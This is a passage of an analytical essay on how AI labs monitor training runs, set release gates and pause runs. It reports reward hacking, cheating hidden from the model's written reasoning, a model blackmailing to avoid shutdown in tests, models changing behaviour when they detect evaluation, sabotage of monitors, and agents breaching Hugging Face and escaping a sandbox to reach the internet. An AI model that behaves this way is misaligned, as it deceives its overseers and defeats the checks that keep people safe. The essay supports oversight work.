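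The replication also gives less support to Anthropic's remedy, inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it won't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. Anthropic had reported fairly clear results with this method. In the replication, the models trained with these prompts misbehaved most on the framing and monitoring tests, although the team tried this on only one model, at one setting.

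With a weaker penalty for drifting, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 project, models learned to cheat faster. With a stronger penalty, they more often worked through an honest solution in their written reasoning and then submitted a cheat, which would make the cheating harder to catch by reading the reasoning. The team compared only a few runs and doesn't claim to have established the cause.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable", citing recent evidence. The replication supports a more cautious conclusion, because its models cheated consistently but misbehaved elsewhere only inconsistently. The researchers also gave the models knowledge of the cheats, deliberately left the loopholes open, and mostly hand-picked the checkpoints they tested, choosing ones from right after cheating peaked. The experiments are good evidence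 that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this kind of damage, but they don't measure how often it happens in runs without planted knowledge or deliberate loopholes.

### What the dashboard would have shown

We can only infer what operators would have seen during these runs. Their machine metrics should have looked normal, since cheating doesn't require a fault. Throughput might even have improved slightly, because a program that exits before its tests run is quick to grade. The reward would probably have been higher in the run with cheating.

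An alarm on the reward could even go off at the wrong time. In one long run at the AI Security Institute, Olmo 32B learned to cheat, its reward collapsed to almost nothing, and then it learned to cheat again, more robustly. A reward monitor would have paged someone about the collapse and stopped alerting once the cheating returned.

Golechha and colleagues could plot the rate of cheating because they had built the loopholes and knew what to look for. They also ran an automatic search for words related to cheating in the models' reasoning, which takes little compute. In some runs the results closely tracked the rate of cheating, but in others Olmo 32B cheated without mentioning it. Those other runs happened by accident, when a misconfiguration combined the invented documents with the prompts describing the cheats. The combination produced the most extreme misbehavior of the project.

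Mistakes in how a company computes rewards can stay hidden for just as long. Developers try not to grade a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because a model that loses points for that reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. An error like this needn't crash anything, since the grader can still return a score for every attempt.

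Operational faults can also help teach a model bad habits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company found only in retrospect that rewarded cheating had risen during the training behind the incident. It also says that unstable infrastructure made it hard to ensure that every exercise could be solved as intended. If an exercise is missing a tool and the model earns a reward by finding a forbidden way around the problem, training makes it more likely to do the same again. Yet an SRE could reasonably treat a missing tool in one exercise out of thousands as a minor fault.

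### Equal scores and unequal honesty

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times with different random seeds and produced something close to the earlier hypothetical example of two runs with matching dashboards and different habits. Their small model (1.5 billion parameters) had to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target, and it had already learned to say so when it failed. The team then rewarded it only for solving the puzzles and measured how often it still admitted its failures.

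The finished models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and reported 26% to 90% of their failures. In the remaining failures, they either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct.

The team then kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of work before adding up the results, which affects the calculation only through rounding. Across six ways of dividing it, the rate of admission ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%. When they repeated a run without changing anything, they got an identical result all five times.

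Restarting can have a similar effect. The team repeatedly resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through a run, varying only the randomness in the model's later attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The spread was usually much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Cluster engineers may change how a job's batches are divided, or move the job to another type of GPU, to keep it running efficiently. Feng and colleagues found that switching between two recent Nvidia chips could change the model's output from the first training step. ByteDance's exact restarts would avoid such a change.

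These changes didn't push the models in a consistent direction. On average, the 20 models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning, and half of them became more candid than before. Whether a model became more or less candid depended largely on luck. The share of puzzles solved also varied considerably among larger models, so the contrast is less clear for them.

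Feng and colleagues suggest that behavior varies most when training barely specifies when it should occur. They taught models to use the sentence "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to use it. After further training, some models never used it and others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Penalizing drift from the original model on failed answers made the models' admissions of failure much more consistent, although the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

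### Ordinary choices with unexpected results

Two developers have published accounts tracing unwanted habits in their released models to reasonable training decisions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, and the habit grew in later models.

The cause was a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses.

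The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality wasn't in use. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples also contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI contrasts the problem with bugs that show up as "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric." The company learned of this one because users and employees noticed the model's odd way of talking.

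A more serious case comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap, and the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining.

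They now think a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was conversation without tools, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own through tools such as email. That had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat.

Several results support this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to the old safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehavior, even though the tools were useless for the requests. So did training on fiction about well-behaved AI systems, which suggests that the model had been imitating the AI villains of science fiction. Misbehavior also became less common during reinforcement learning, so that stage is an unlikely source. The team ran most of these experiments on smaller Claude models rather than repeating the original training.

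### What researchers could have noticed

Researchers watch a run as well as operators do, by following the reward and reading samples of the model's output. A defender of current practice could therefore say that these cases merely show why model behavior is the researchers' job.

Some of the evidence supports this defense. A researcher who was awake could have caught OpenAI's flipped sign in minutes. Anthropic found the blackmail because it ran an alignment assessment during training, which it did for the first time with the Claude 4 models. The company took much longer to find the cause, but it knew about the behavior.

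Reading samples works less well for a habit that is rare and looks innocent. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentioned goblins before the 175% increase. Someone who read 300 answers from each version would find, on average, 0.3 that mentioned goblins in the old version and 0.8 in the new one, so they would probably notice nothing. A computer can count a word in millions of answers, but someone has to think of looking for that word first.

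Samples from training also don't show how a model behaves elsewhere. A programmer who read Olmo's solutions carefully would find the cheats, but would need a separate test to find out whether the model would frame a colleague, because no colleagues appear in the solutions. Developers don't always have the relevant test. After releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluations for sycophancy, according to the statement quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

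A test can also make a problem look solved when it isn't, if developers train the model on scenarios too similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how they were being graded or overseen during some of their reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues took an Olmo model that had learned to cheat and added a note to its prompt saying that it was being evaluated. The note reduced misbehavior more than an instruction to behave well did, though the team tested only two models and isn't confident in the result.

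## Error budgets and release gates for model behavior

Once a company can measure an unwanted behavior in a model, it has to decide how much of it is acceptable. For ordinary faults, SREs use an error budget, which lets a team keep making changes until failures reach an agreed number. A company could treat behavior the same way and allow, say, one harmful answer in a million. Alternatively, it could use a release gate, which stops the team from proceeding until it shows that doing so is safe. An exhausted budget also stops releases, but until then the team doesn't have to show that each change is safe.

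### What an error budget assumes

An error budget makes sense if engineers can count failures and learn of them soon, if the failures are roughly independent, and if each does limited harm that the company can undo. A failed search query usually meets all these conditions.

Language model failures include a chatbot giving the wrong date for a treaty, a chatbot telling someone that a weak business plan is brilliant, and a coding agent, on rare occasions, weakening the software that monitors it while appearing to do its assigned task.

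| Assumption | Wrong answer | Flattering answer | Rare sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can count failures | Yes, if they know the right answer | Only by comparing answers | Only if they can tell sabotage from a bug |
| Failures are roughly independent | Often | No, the habit runs through many conversations | No, every copy has the same tendency |
| Each failure does limited harm | Usually | Usually, but it adds up | No |
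| The company can undo the harm | Usually | It can fix the model, but not a decision the user has made | Perhaps not |
| The company finds out soon | Often, from users | Not if users enjoy the flattery | Not if the model hides it |

Flattery is hard to count because some plans deserve praise. A tester can present the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's, and compare the verdicts. Over 1,000 such pairs, the average difference is a fair measure of flattery. A company could set a target for that average, but it still wouldn't know how many of a given day's answers were flattery. Complaints are also a poor measure because people who get a compliment may click the thumbs-up button, so an error budget based on complaints could show fewer errors as the flattery got worse.

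Sabotage is hard to count reliably because a missing check in the monitoring software may be an attack or an honest mistake. If it was an attack and a reviewer logs it as a bug, it counts against the wrong error budget. An error budget also gives every failure the same weight. If a company allows 1,000 failures a day, an agent copying itself to an outside server uses up only one of them.

Rolling a sabotaging model back to an older version doesn't repair other models it helped train. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading, and remove the effects, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026). Good records would show which models to retrain, but the developer would still have to retrain them.

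### The arithmetic of rare failures

A service that handles a billion requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million would have 1,000 failures daily. That would be a superb record if the failures were wrong dates, but alarming if they were attempts to disable monitoring, even if almost none succeeded.

It is also hard to show that a rate is that low. The formula for sampling passing attempts applies here too. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs so many clean trials (*n*) that a model with rate *p* would produce them only 5% of the time:

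(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures.

Testing a model on 3 million short questions is practical, but an agent is more likely to sabotage something in the middle of a long task. If each trial takes an hour, 3 million trials take 342 years of running time, or 12.5 days with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if the agent passed, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the tester would need 3 billion trials, which is as many requests as the service handles in three days.

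The trials also have to be representative, meaning that situations come up in the test as often as in real use. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to edit its monitor's code unobserved, and the agent takes one such opportunity in 100. Its overall rate of sabotage is then one in a million, and testers would need about 3 million representative trials for a 95% chance of catching it. If the test never includes the opportunity, the agent will pass however many trials are run. If the testers guess the trigger and create it in every trial, they need only about 300 trials for the same 95% chance, provided the agent doesn't recognize the test.

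### Failures that arrive together

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so its failures can occur together. If failures are independent, a billion requests a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate will produce about 1,000 failures a day, and the daily count will rarely differ from that by more than 100.

A model might commit sabotage only when it reads that its developer plans to retire it. If such news comes out on one day in 1,000, and a million requests go wrong on each such day and none on the others, the average is still 1,000 failures a day. But a team that watched the service for 90 days would have a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

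A shared disposition also makes having one copy of a model check another less useful. If one copy sabotages 1% of tasks and a second copy independently misses 1% of the sabotage, sabotage goes undetected in one task in 10,000. If the same circumstances trigger both failures, the rate could be one in 100.

Outages aren't independent either. When a data center loses power, every request there fails at once. Error budgets still work in that case because an outage is obvious, ends when the power returns, and usually does each user little harm. Failures that happen together are much more dangerous if they are also hidden, severe or permanent.

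Tolerated failures can also multiply during training. A web service that loses one request in 1,000 today will probably lose about as many tomorrow, but reward hacking tends to spread, as in the programming example. If it starts at 0.1% of attempts and doubles every 50 steps, it passes 10% within 350 steps. A team could therefore be well within its error budget when a problem begins, even though it should stop the problem immediately.

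### Faults that suit a budget

The people who developed error budgets would probably accept all this, because they exempted pacemakers from the start and have since warned of losses that must never occur. Error budgets were meant for frequent, mild faults, and models have many of these.

A company could check 2,000 randomly chosen answers a day for factual errors and set an error budget of 2%. The standard error at that rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would usually stand out within a day. The company could release new versions while the rate stayed within the budget and switch to repairs when it didn't. This works for a model in use, where engineers can hold back the next change. In training, they would have to pause the run or return it to a checkpoint when the budget ran out.

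Users seem willing to put up with mild faults. In his Google Prodcast interview, Underwood says that most users would accept one and a half or two fewer nines of reliability in return for twice the quota. Two fewer nines means 100 times as many failures, so that 10% of requests fail instead of 0.1%, for example. Users can reasonably make that trade because they get the extra capacity and also suffer the errors, whereas an agent's sabotage may harm people who have never used the service.

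Wrong facts, broken formatting and needless refusals suit an error budget. Flattery needs both a budget and a release gate. A company can limit the average difference between paired verdicts, but it also needs a gate to block any version that encourages delusions or dangerous plans. OpenAI has treated sycophancy as a possible reason to block a launch since 2025. Sabotage, lying to overseers and breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running the model's code) all need a gate, and one confirmed case should count as evidence about every copy of the model, not as one error against a budget.

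### From capability gates to safety cases

The early gates for frontier models depended mostly on capability. Underwood describes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a very explicit rule that a model with certain abilities needs matching security controls. Before joining Anthropic, he had assumed security teams used such policies to market themselves, but the company's head of security told him the policy was simply what they did.

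In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Models that reached the "Critical" level also required safeguards during development. It is easier to build a gate around a capability than around the absence of a behavior, because one success proves that a model can do something, but no number of trials proves that it never will.

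A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the method entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed using it for decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems. Anthropic had adopted a similar idea by 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's plan for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

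A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, so it needn't rest on millions of clean trials. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in one task in 10,000, its sandbox stops 99% of attempts, and a monitor catches 99% of the rest. One task in 100 million then ends in undetected sabotage. That figure assumes the safeguards fail independently, but an agent that can escape the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of the attempts that get past the sandbox, the rate is 50 times higher.

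### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI applied this kind of gate to a training run before it published any guidelines. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was doing smaller runs first to see how the model behaved and to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

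OpenAI published the guidelines on September 28 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

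卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, says the documentation should cover the sandbox, the monitoring, and how the model learns. For the last of these, developers should review the training data, adjust the graders, and use AI agents to find and repair exercises that reward cheating. They should also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior. These steps go well beyond machine health and would directly address the flawed grader in the programming example.

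Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take it seriously.

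OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if new information, such as the discovery of a security hole, might invalidate the case, even if no failure has occurred. An error budget counts only failures, so the same discovery would change nothing until somebody exploited the hole.

### Three stages and a shelved model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a longer series of gates. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, then to public release. Before each move, a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or abandon the release.

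During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Risk increases greatly when staff start using the model, because it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before staff can use it, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of staff's work with Codex, its coding tool, to measure how the model tends to behave.

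Replaying real work makes the trials more representative than invented puzzles, but it can't cover opportunities for sabotage that have never come up in that work. Staff use then supplies more evidence, and before a public release OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts from that stage for changes in the model's behavior. Sample size is still a limit, since a million staff tasks without sabotage would rule out only rates above about three in a million. For its most capable models, OpenAI also brings in outside testers before release.

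At least one model has failed a release gate because of its behavior. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

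The decision shows that someone at OpenAI was measuring disposition and had enough authority to cancel a commercial launch over it. But the model was already close to release, so the gate protected customers after any risk to the company's own systems during training had passed or gone unnoticed. The decision is also evidence only about faults the tests could detect, and a model that sabotaged its monitor in one task in a million could easily have passed those tests.

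### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that most of the AI literature instead justifies a finished model at deployment, on the grounds that its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because the engines passed their tests.

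Feakins and colleagues also criticize how researchers build the arguments in safety cases. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They think a separate safety case for pretraining, which other researchers propose, would hide how decisions at different stages affect each other. They warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety," a document that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made.

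Some AI researchers reject safety cases as a method. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Another group objects that a company could present one compelling case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development and continuing to test after release, so both objections apply only to the version that AI researchers have been using.

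OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of this criticism. They apply before and during a training run, and they cover data, graders and accountability as well as test results. But they start with reinforcement learning, while Feakins and colleagues would also include earlier choices, such as what to leave out of pretraining to limit dangerous knowledge.

The arithmetic of rare failures supports the emphasis on how developers build a system. If testing can't rule out a rare disposition, some of the confidence in a model has to come from knowing how training produced it. Aircraft engineers understand how an aircraft's construction affects its behavior far better than AI developers understand how training affects a model's. Anthropic, for instance, found the blackmail by its Claude 4 models long before it could explain the cause.

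### Who controls the gates

If a head of safety can veto a training run, someone outside the reliability team has the authority to act on the model's behavior, so on paper the fourth premise of the charge no longer holds at OpenAI. This is a recent change. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations about safeguards, and the company's leadership could reject them.

The veto's effectiveness depends on the information behind it and the independence of the people who hold it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in autumn 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he believes the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule, because going from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

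A dissent report also depends on staff who feel free to dissent. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side of the dispute in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying that they acted within the company's norms and that the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak up. They also warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which would weaken the evidence at every gate.

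A safety committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation sits above the executives and oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of the company, sees early signs that the foundation isn't exercising enough oversight and may lack the staff and access to do it. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information isn't public.

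The law doesn't clearly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated by California and the EU, and it applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and some it uses internally. The training guidelines are OpenAI's own, and the company expects to keep changing them.

Companies can respond differently to similar risks. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed common gates, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal would begin with a check on how well people can monitor a model,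 but it doesn't specify when a company must take that check or what it must do to pass.

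## On-call duty and the authority to stop a run

A release gate applies at moments chosen in advance, such as before a run continues. Between those moments, on-call staff decide what to do when something looks wrong. Automated recovery favors keeping the run going, as the third premise says. Whether on-call staff do the same depends on what pages them and what they have authority to stop.

### What pages an engineer during training

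On a large cluster, most faults have to be handled without paging anyone. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift allows four a day. Software therefore has to handle at least 76 of the 80, or 95%, for people to reasonably cover the rest.

The rest are likely to be awkward cases, such as a job that hangs again after the software has replaced machines and restarted it, or a slowdown with no obvious cause. A monitor that tracks the loss can also alert people, as K2-Horizon's does, and Anthropic's pretraining engineers may well look into a strange loss curve. They would need a different kind of alert to learn that the model had started deceiving people.

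Companies also pay outside providers so that their engineers are interrupted less often. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, advertises software that continuously checks machines and automatically replaces any whose health falls below a threshold. The company promises fewer interruptions and fewer wasted GPU hours.

The preference for restarting quickly makes financial sense. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, a stalled run on 16,384 of them wastes about $33,000 an hour, while a failed ten-minute restart wastes about $5,500. Leaving the cluster idle during a six-hour investigation costs as much as 36 failed restarts, so an engineer who doesn't know the cause at 3 a.m. should usually restart first.

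### Half an hour to show that an alert is false

OpenAI adopted a very different rule for model behavior in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Seven years earlier, the company's researchers had proposed letting labelers stop a training run.

The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. Those teams then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the pause should come within an hour of detection.

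The choice of teams matters as much as the deadline. The researchers know the run best and can often recognize a false alarm fastest, but they have the most to lose from a pause. Safety and security staff have less reason to want the run to continue. Because the page goes to all three teams, a researcher can't dismiss an alert without the others knowing about it.

OpenAI's list of teams doesn't include reliability engineers. They may have to carry out a pause, but they don't have to judge whether the model has misbehaved. Underwood would probably approve, since he thinks finding dangerous behavior takes specialists.

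OpenAI doesn't specify what counts as conclusive, or who makes the decision when the teams disagree. On a strict reading, any team can force a pause, because the alert isn't conclusively false while that team has serious doubts. On a looser reading, the most senior person on the call could overrule the doubters.

### What the rule covers and costs

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier reinforcement learning runs and its own staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. The fourth premise was therefore already doubtful for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, at least with regard to monitoring.

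OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. After concluding on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The requirement doesn't cover pretraining. A model that is learning to predict text can't take actions that would trigger an alert, though it may still pick up knowledge or habits that matter later.

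OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing that models use to produce output), though the amount varies considerably between jobs. The estimate doesn't apply to all of the company's computing, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what share of the total it monitors.

Xiaomi spent 43.8% of its published $2.6 million budget on generating attempts, so a 20% surcharge on that part would add roughly $228,000, or 8.8% of the budget, to the cost of a whole run. ByteDance's check for faulty arithmetic slowed training by 0.86%. Monitoring behavior may therefore cost around ten times as much as monitoring chips, though the comparison involves three companies with different systems.

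OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. By comparison, ByteDance's average recovery time for common GPU errors is 93 seconds.

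Smaller training runs and product work continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many jobs involving Astra or hacking research stayed on hold after the two weeks, until they could meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments so that the people studying the problem could resume first.

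### Restart by default, stop by default

Under the August rule, OpenAI expects a job to stop after a serious behavioral alert unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. This reverses the usual practice for hardware alerts, after which the job restarts unless someone has a reason to keep it stopped.

| | Hardware alert | Serious behavioral alert at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | A GPU disappears or a job hangs | An agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary |
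| First response | Software replaces machines | Three teams investigate |
| If nobody knows the cause | Restart the job | Pause the job after 30 minutes |
| Cost of a wrong guess | Another crash | An idle cluster |

Both defaults can be right, because the cost of a mistake is so different. Let *p* be the probability that a behavioral alert is real, *D* the damage that a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile on average when:

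*p* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *D*

At $2 per GPU-hour, a six-hour pause on 16,384 GPUs costs about $197,000. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. If a pause would prevent another investigation like that, it is worthwhile when the alert has at least a 5% chance of being real at the lower estimate, or 1.3% at the higher one. Counting harm to people outside the company would lower both thresholds. The team should therefore pause even if it thinks the alert is probably false.

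Site reliability engineers prefer to restart a run because most hardware faults do little harm, but they can accept a different default when the harm is worse. Google's advice to take down a contacts app that leaks private data already follows this reasoning.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the monitoring sends one top-priority alert a day, all of them false, and the teams clear 90% within half an hour. They would still have to pause about three times a month, for six hours each time, which would take up a tolerable but noticeable 2.5% of the month. A team with ten false alarms a day would lose a quarter of its training time and would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts that were probably false without conclusively showing that they were.

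### An alert in September

A real incident tested OpenAI's rule on September 20, when an agent in a training environment reached the public internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully contacted an outside service, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

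The first part went well by SRE standards. Google typically allows five minutes to respond to a page about an urgent system. But acknowledging an alert only shows that somebody has seen it. Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run within about half an hour of the page, so they were roughly two hours late. The automatic stop may have contributed to the delay, since people have less reason to act if they think software has already done so.

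OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), before resuming, the company had to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break the safeguards.

The company also decided never to resume training that model and instead planned a new run with additional alignment work. Automated recovery would have continued training the same model.

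### A halt within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system connects to every research job that uses model output, which includes the attempts a model makes during training and evaluation.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a stop works. Each job needs permission to obtain more output from a model. To stop a job, Control Room marks its ID as terminated, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI wants to make stops immediate. The system covers all research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it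 to other research. Models that serve the public have separate arrangements.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the run, not when the alert goes off. If the teams take their full half hour to decide, the halt takes only 2% of the time between the page and the stop. OpenAI can therefore save far more time by letting software make some of the decisions than by speeding up the halt. Depending on the risk, its monitoring can now alert people or pause a job directly. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job stops automatically if the monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

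Control Room also makes it harder for recovery software to undo a stop by restarting the job as if it had crashed. The restarted job would get no output from the model as long as it kept the same ID. If it got a new one, the stop would have to apply to the new ID too.

If Control Room fails, all the jobs that depend on it lose permission to run until it recovers. SREs often try to avoid this kind of dependence because one fault can stop everything. With 99.9% availability, Control Room would interrupt OpenAI's frontier research for about 43 minutes a month, so the company has a strong reason to have good reliability engineers maintain it. If it fails too often, researchers will want a way to bypass it.

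### Practices from three US agencies

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published broader advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The ten practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

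The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can happen entirely inside the company and doesn't have to involve hacking. An unauthorized payment could count. But if an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed.

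A near-miss is an event that doesn't become an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a password it doesn't need and leave it unused, which wouldn't count as a failure in an error budget. The agencies want companies to be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after a near-miss as well as after an incident, so a company needn't wait for the agent to use the password.

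They also want companies to agree beforehand on criteria and severity scores for both kinds of event. A company might give its lowest score to an agent that opens an irrelevant file and its highest to one that copies a model to an outside server, and page different people for each. The scores would separate these two events, whereas an error budget counts each as one failure. But the agencies list severity scores among the areas that need future work, so companies can't yet assume that one company's scores mean the same thing as another's.

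Drills are the most familiar of these practices to an SRE. A company could send a false alert about a harmless test job in the middle of the night and time how long the job takes to stop. If an automatic stop fails one time in ten, 20 drills have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure. Drills would also show whether the person who acknowledges the page knows how to stop the job by hand.

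The agencies want the company to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. This condition is sensible, but a better sandbox doesn't change the model inside it. OpenAI went further when it abandoned the September model, because it treated the model as part of the fault.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic softened its commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, and that in August it said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

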